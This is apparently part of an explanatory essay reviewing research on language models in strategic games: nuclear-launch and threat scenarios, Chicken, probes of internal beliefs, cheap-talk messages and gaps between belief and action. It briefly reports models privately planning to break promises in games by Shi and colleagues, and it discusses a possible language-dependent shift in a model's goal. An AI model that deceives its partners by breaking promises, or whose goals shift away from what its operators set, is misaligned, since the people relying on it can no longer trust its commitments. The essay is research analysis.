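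Claude Opus nearly stated its goal in one Japanese answer from the losing version. It correctly wrote that Alpha could win at once by launching and would certainly lose otherwise, but concluded, "We accept defeat." Sonnet's launch rates in Japanese also still followed the strategic need, at 90 percent when Alpha was losing, 17 percent when it was tied and 0 percent when it was ahead. A model that had lost track of the game would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

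Haiku's choices are more likely to reflect confusion. In English, it launched 10 times out of 30 when Alpha was tied but only 3 times when Alpha was losing and needed the launch more. Chance could explain some of that difference.

Choices alone can't settle the matter, so an experimenter should also ask what effect a threat would have. Suppose a government can threaten war over an island. If the rival gives way, the government gains 10, and if not, war costs it 30. The threat is worth making if the chance that the rival gives way is above 75 percent. The model should forecast that chance twice, once for a leader who is visibly bound to carry out the threat and once for a leader who can still back down. It should then advise a leader who could make the binding threat. Here are four possible sets of answers:

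| | Rival gives way if leader is bound | Rival gives way if leader can back down | Advises the binding threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 80% | 30% | Yes |
| Japanese prompt, changed goal | 80% | 30% | No |
| Japanese prompt, changed view of the rival | 60% | 20% | No |
| Japanese prompt, lost concept | 50% | 50% | No |

The last three rows give the same advice for different reasons. In the second row, the model still expects the threat to work but may count war as a loss of 100, which makes the threat worth −12 on average. In the third, it understands commitment but predicts that this rival will be stubborn, which the experimenter can check against what the rival does. The last row is the only one where the model no longer understands why binding oneself matters.

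The forecast and the advice should come from separate conversations, because a model that has already refused to threaten war might lower its forecast to justify the refusal. Panda and Reddie praise Payne's nuclear tournament for making models forecast before they acted, but a forecast would have been no use in Touchent's game because Beta could not respond to a launch.

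## Whether what a model believes about an opponent reaches its choice

When driver A throws out the steering wheel in Chicken, driver B has to notice, conclude that A will go straight, and therefore swerve. If a model playing B crashes, it could have failed at any of these steps, and even a model that swerves may not have concluded that A will go straight.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (May 2026) tries to separate the steps. It mainly tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, open-weight models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. The models played three games. They had to work out the opponent's habits in a repeated game with two choices, the other players' cards in a small poker game, and which player didn't know the secret word in a party game called The Chameleon. None of these games involves a threat, but each requires a player to infer something about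 others before choosing.

### Reading a belief from the network

A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, which the layers of its network revise in turn before the last layer produces the next word. A probe is a simple formula for predicting a fact from one of these lists. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers find the weights using games where they know the answer, then test the probe on new games. If it predicts well, the network contained the information in a form that a simple formula can extract.

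The probes read the network just before the model chose its move. The researchers call the result the model's internal belief, though the model may have this information without ever using it. They also asked the model the same question in words, and the probes were more accurate than its stated answers in four of five tests. The exception was guessing the secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the network.

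A probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading one that the model had already computed. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of formula on the facts in the prompt. This formula did no better than chance at predicting the game's equilibrium or which of two described types the opponent was, so the network must have computed at least part of those answers. But the formula predicted the opponent's habits almost as well as the probe did, so the model's "belief" about those habits may be little more than a count of past moves.

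The models had more trouble when they had to combine several inferences. The probes for the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75 percent of the time when the prompt described how often each type chose each option. Accuracy fell below 65 percent when those habits also depended on the kind of round, and was sometimes close to chance when the models had to work them out from payoffs.

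The models also learned too little from new evidence late in a game. Suppose one type of opponent chooses A 28 percent of the time and the other 63 percent. A player who starts out thinking the two types are equally likely should, after seeing an A, raise the probability of the second type from 50 to 69 percent. Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little in later ones. A model with this weakness could be slow to notice that a rival that used to bluff has begun to carry out its threats.

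### A good belief and a poor choice

The researchers then compared the models' choices in the two-choice game with the best responses to their beliefs. On a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and choosing with perfect knowledge of the opponent's habits scores 100, Llama scored about 34, but would have scored about 97 if it had always chosen the best response to its internal belief. For the three models, following the internal belief would have raised the expected payoff in about 95 percent of games. The models would also have chosen better if they had followed their stated beliefs.

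These numbers probably overstate how often a model's belief about the opponent failed to affect its choice. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in half the games one option was better whatever the opponent did. In their sample prompt, B earns 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent chooses A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent chooses B. Choosing correctly here requires no belief about the opponent, so a player who chooses A has misread the payoffs. Separate results for the other half of the games would better measure the gap between belief and choice.

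Some of the mistakes had even less to do with strategy. Llama often gave the best option a probability above 90 percent when it was labeled A, but a much lower one when it was labeled B. Listing B first made no difference, so the bias was toward the letter rather than the position. The prompt also required a single-letter answer, so the models could not calculate in writing.

To test whether beliefs affected choices, the researchers changed the model's internal numbers in the direction the probe associated with a different opponent. In about 70 percent of trials of the two-choice game, this moved the model's choice probabilities closer to those it had when it really faced such an opponent. Chance would give 50 percent, so the beliefs had a weak influence. Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed choices much more but didn't consistently raise payoffs.

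A model could also choose well without accurate beliefs. When the opponent's type was hardest to identify, Llama's beliefs about it were least accurate, yet it chose a best response 94 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that it responded directly to the past moves and payoffs. The task may also have been easier than it looks, because the opponents' habits came from the equilibrium of a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and against a mixed equilibrium strategy either option is a best response.

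### The same game with a chief executive

The researchers retold the two-choice game as a series of decisions by a chief executive who regularly meets a counterpart from another firm. The findings about beliefs didn't change. The probes were still more accurate than the models' stated answers, and the models still had trouble with combined inferences and got worse at updating as the game went on.

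The paper concludes that the abstract presentation caused neither gap. But the researchers used the retelling to test only how the models formed and updated beliefs, and did not repeat the comparison between beliefs and choices. That comparison matters more here because the story came from a study by Lorè and Heydari in which GPT-4's choices depended heavily on the story it was given. A story could change how a model acts on its forecast of an opponent without changing the forecast itself.

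### Messages that steady play

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied how a partner's message affects later choices. They used four much smaller open-weight models, Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Two copies of the same model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken (under the name Snowdrift), or one of two games in which cooperation is easier. In one of those two, Harmony, option A earns more whatever the other player does. Each game came in six framings, including a neutral one, a friendship and a diplomatic relationship. In half the matches, the players exchanged a short message before every round.

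Players changed their choice from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. A player who chose at random with fixed probabilities would switch at most half the time, so many players were alternating when there were no messages.

| Model | Switched without messages | Reduction with messages, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 83 |
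| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 15 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 8 |

Most of the average effect therefore came from two models that chose A, B, A, B without messages, even in Harmony, where B was always a mistake. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency not to repeat the previous answer could explain this pattern. Messages increased switching in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and all five involved stories about friends or colleagues.

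Stable play isn't necessarily correct. A player who chose B in all ten rounds of Harmony would never switch but would be wrong every time. In Chicken, messages raised the rate of swerving from 62 to 84 percent and the average payoff from 2.25 to 2.81 points per round, close to the 3 points that each player gets when both swerve. But a player who is confident that the other will swerve could get 5 points by going straight, at the risk of retaliation later. A low rate of switching can't show whether the players weighed that gain against the risk.

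### How a message affects later play

A message can affect a choice directly, or it can change an early move that then influences every later round. To isolate the direct effect, Lorè and colleagues had the models choose again at each point in games they had already played, changing only the latest message. From the models' choice probabilities, the researchers calculated how often choices in neighboring rounds would differ. If a model has a 90 percent chance of choosing A in each round, its choices will differ 18 percent of the time.

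For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 13 points compared with no message. Unrelated sentences, such as "The sky is blue," reduced it by 7 points, but the same sentences increased it by 8 points when the prompt presented them as the partner's message. Qwen therefore responded both to what the text said and to who seemed to have sent it.

The latest message had almost no effect on Granite, although messages had reduced its switching in full games by 74 points. Earlier messages and the moves that followed them may explain the difference. The instructions may also have contributed, because the prompt for games with messages was longer and included advice on how to treat what the partner said.

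In another test, the researchers paired the partner's last move with a standard message, either a friendly one about mutual benefit or a selfish one about putting its own score first. Compared with the friendly message, the selfish one increased Granite's expected switching by 20 points after the partner had chosen A and reduced it by 13 points after the partner had chosen B. The other three models also interpreted messages in light of the partner's last move, which is part of judging whether a promise is credible. But expected switching doesn't show whether a model believed a friendly message from a partner who had just exploited it.

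In the last test, researchers studied the internal numbers of Qwen and Falcon in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They averaged each model's numbers after friendly messages and again after selfish ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction. Whenever the model chose a move, they removed the part of its internal numbers that lay along this direction and kept the rest. The models still wrote messages as before.

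Removing the direction at one of the later layers raised Qwen's switching from 6 to 70 percent over full games, and Falcon's by as much as 58 points. Steady play in these models therefore depended on something in the later layers. But the researchers didn't run full games with a random direction removed, so other removals at those layers might have had the same effect. The two messages also favored different moves, so the direction could represent a preference for A rather than anything the partner meant.

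### Do larger models have the same gap?

Newer models probably wouldn't alternate like Qwen and Granite, and seem to have a smaller gap between belief and choice. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* also tested GPT-5.4 mini. Following its own stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5 percent of trials in games with two options, and in 28.1 percent in games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, stated more accurate beliefs and showed little preference for particular letters. The researchers couldn't probe any of these models because their developers don't release the networks.

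For a frontier model, forming a belief about an opponent may be harder than using it. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had GPT-5.4 play hide-and-seek with two hiding places against programs that learned from its moves. The researchers knew the exact probability each program assigned to GPT-5.4 choosing each place. When GPT-5.4 estimated these probabilities from past moves, its typical error was about 16 percentage points, compared with about 11 for always answering 50 percent.

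In a separate test with 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 made the better choice 36 times when it relied on its own estimate and 52 times when the researchers gave it the true figure. It used the true figure reliably, though this takes only a short step of reasoning, since a seeker who expects you to hide on the left will probably look there. A model like this might respond well to a commitment described in the prompt but badly to a reputation it had to infer from an opponent's behavior.

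Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, found a similar contrast in four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the prompt described how the opponent reasoned, the models' stated beliefs and choices matched closely. When the models had to infer this from 30 past moves, their stated beliefs and choices often diverged, especially if the moves were very random.

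One of these apparent failures was a good choice. In this game, each player picks a number from 50 to 70 and gets that many points, plus 24 if the number is exactly 2 below the opponent's. The models correctly identified an opponent whose usual choice was 52, but in 64 of 80 trials they picked 70 instead of 50. Zhang and Sarkar count this as a mistake. But by their own formula, the opponent chose 52 only about 76 percent of the time, so picking 50 would earn about 68.3 points on average, less than the guaranteed 70 points from picking 70. The models may have stated the opponent's most likely move but allowed for the others when choosing their own.

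Gaps between knowing and doing also appear outside games against an opponent. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that models moving through simple grids often represented relevant information more reliably than they acted on it. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports that such gaps caused most errors on agent tasks in every strong system it tested, including a reasoning model. The problem therefore isn't confined to small models, though the size of the gap measured in small models doesn't carry over to larger ones.

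### Can stated reasoning show what drove a choice?

Many of the experiments on threats and promises rely on what models wrote about their opponents. An explanation written after a choice can't have caused it. A forecast or private plan written beforehand, such as the plans to break promises in the games by Shi and colleagues, could have caused the choice, but asking a model for one may change what it does.

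*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives three possible reasons why a model might know something about another player and not act on it. The model may lack the full ability, it may have the ability but use it only when asked, or the information may have no connection to the choice. Prompting a model to consider its partner's likely move has improved play in some games, which supports the second explanation. Payne asked the models for a forecast every turn of his nuclear game, which may have made them more attentive to their opponents, though Gemini still misread GPT-5.2 at a critical moment.

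If a model's choice matches its stated belief, that is only weak evidence that the belief caused the choice, because the model could pick a move first and then describe an opponent who would justify it. Zhang and Sarkar claim only that beliefs and choices are consistent. They also found that models chose correctly more often when their reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected them to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 40 percent of the time with such reasoning and 19 percent without it. The reasoning may have helped, or Sonnet may have been more likely to write it when the opponent was easy to predict.

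In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for their beliefs and choices about medical diagnoses in separate conversations. If a model gives two groups of patients the same 30 percent chance of being ill but recommends treatment mostly for the group that turns out to be sicker, its choices contain information that its stated belief left out. They found such discrepancies, though they were small for the strongest models. The same test would work for threats. If a model gives two rivals the same chance of carrying out a threat but backs down mostly to the one that later does so, its choice depends on something besides its forecast.

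An experimenter can also change the belief directly. Suppose the other driver in the steering-wheel game throws out the wheel, and the model swerves after forecasting a 95 percent chance that this driver will go straight. The experimenter could then describe another driver and state that the chance is 5 percent, which is low enough to make going straight the better choice. If the model now goes straight, its forecast plausibly explains why it swerved the first time, but if it swerves again, it may be swerving regardless of the forecast.
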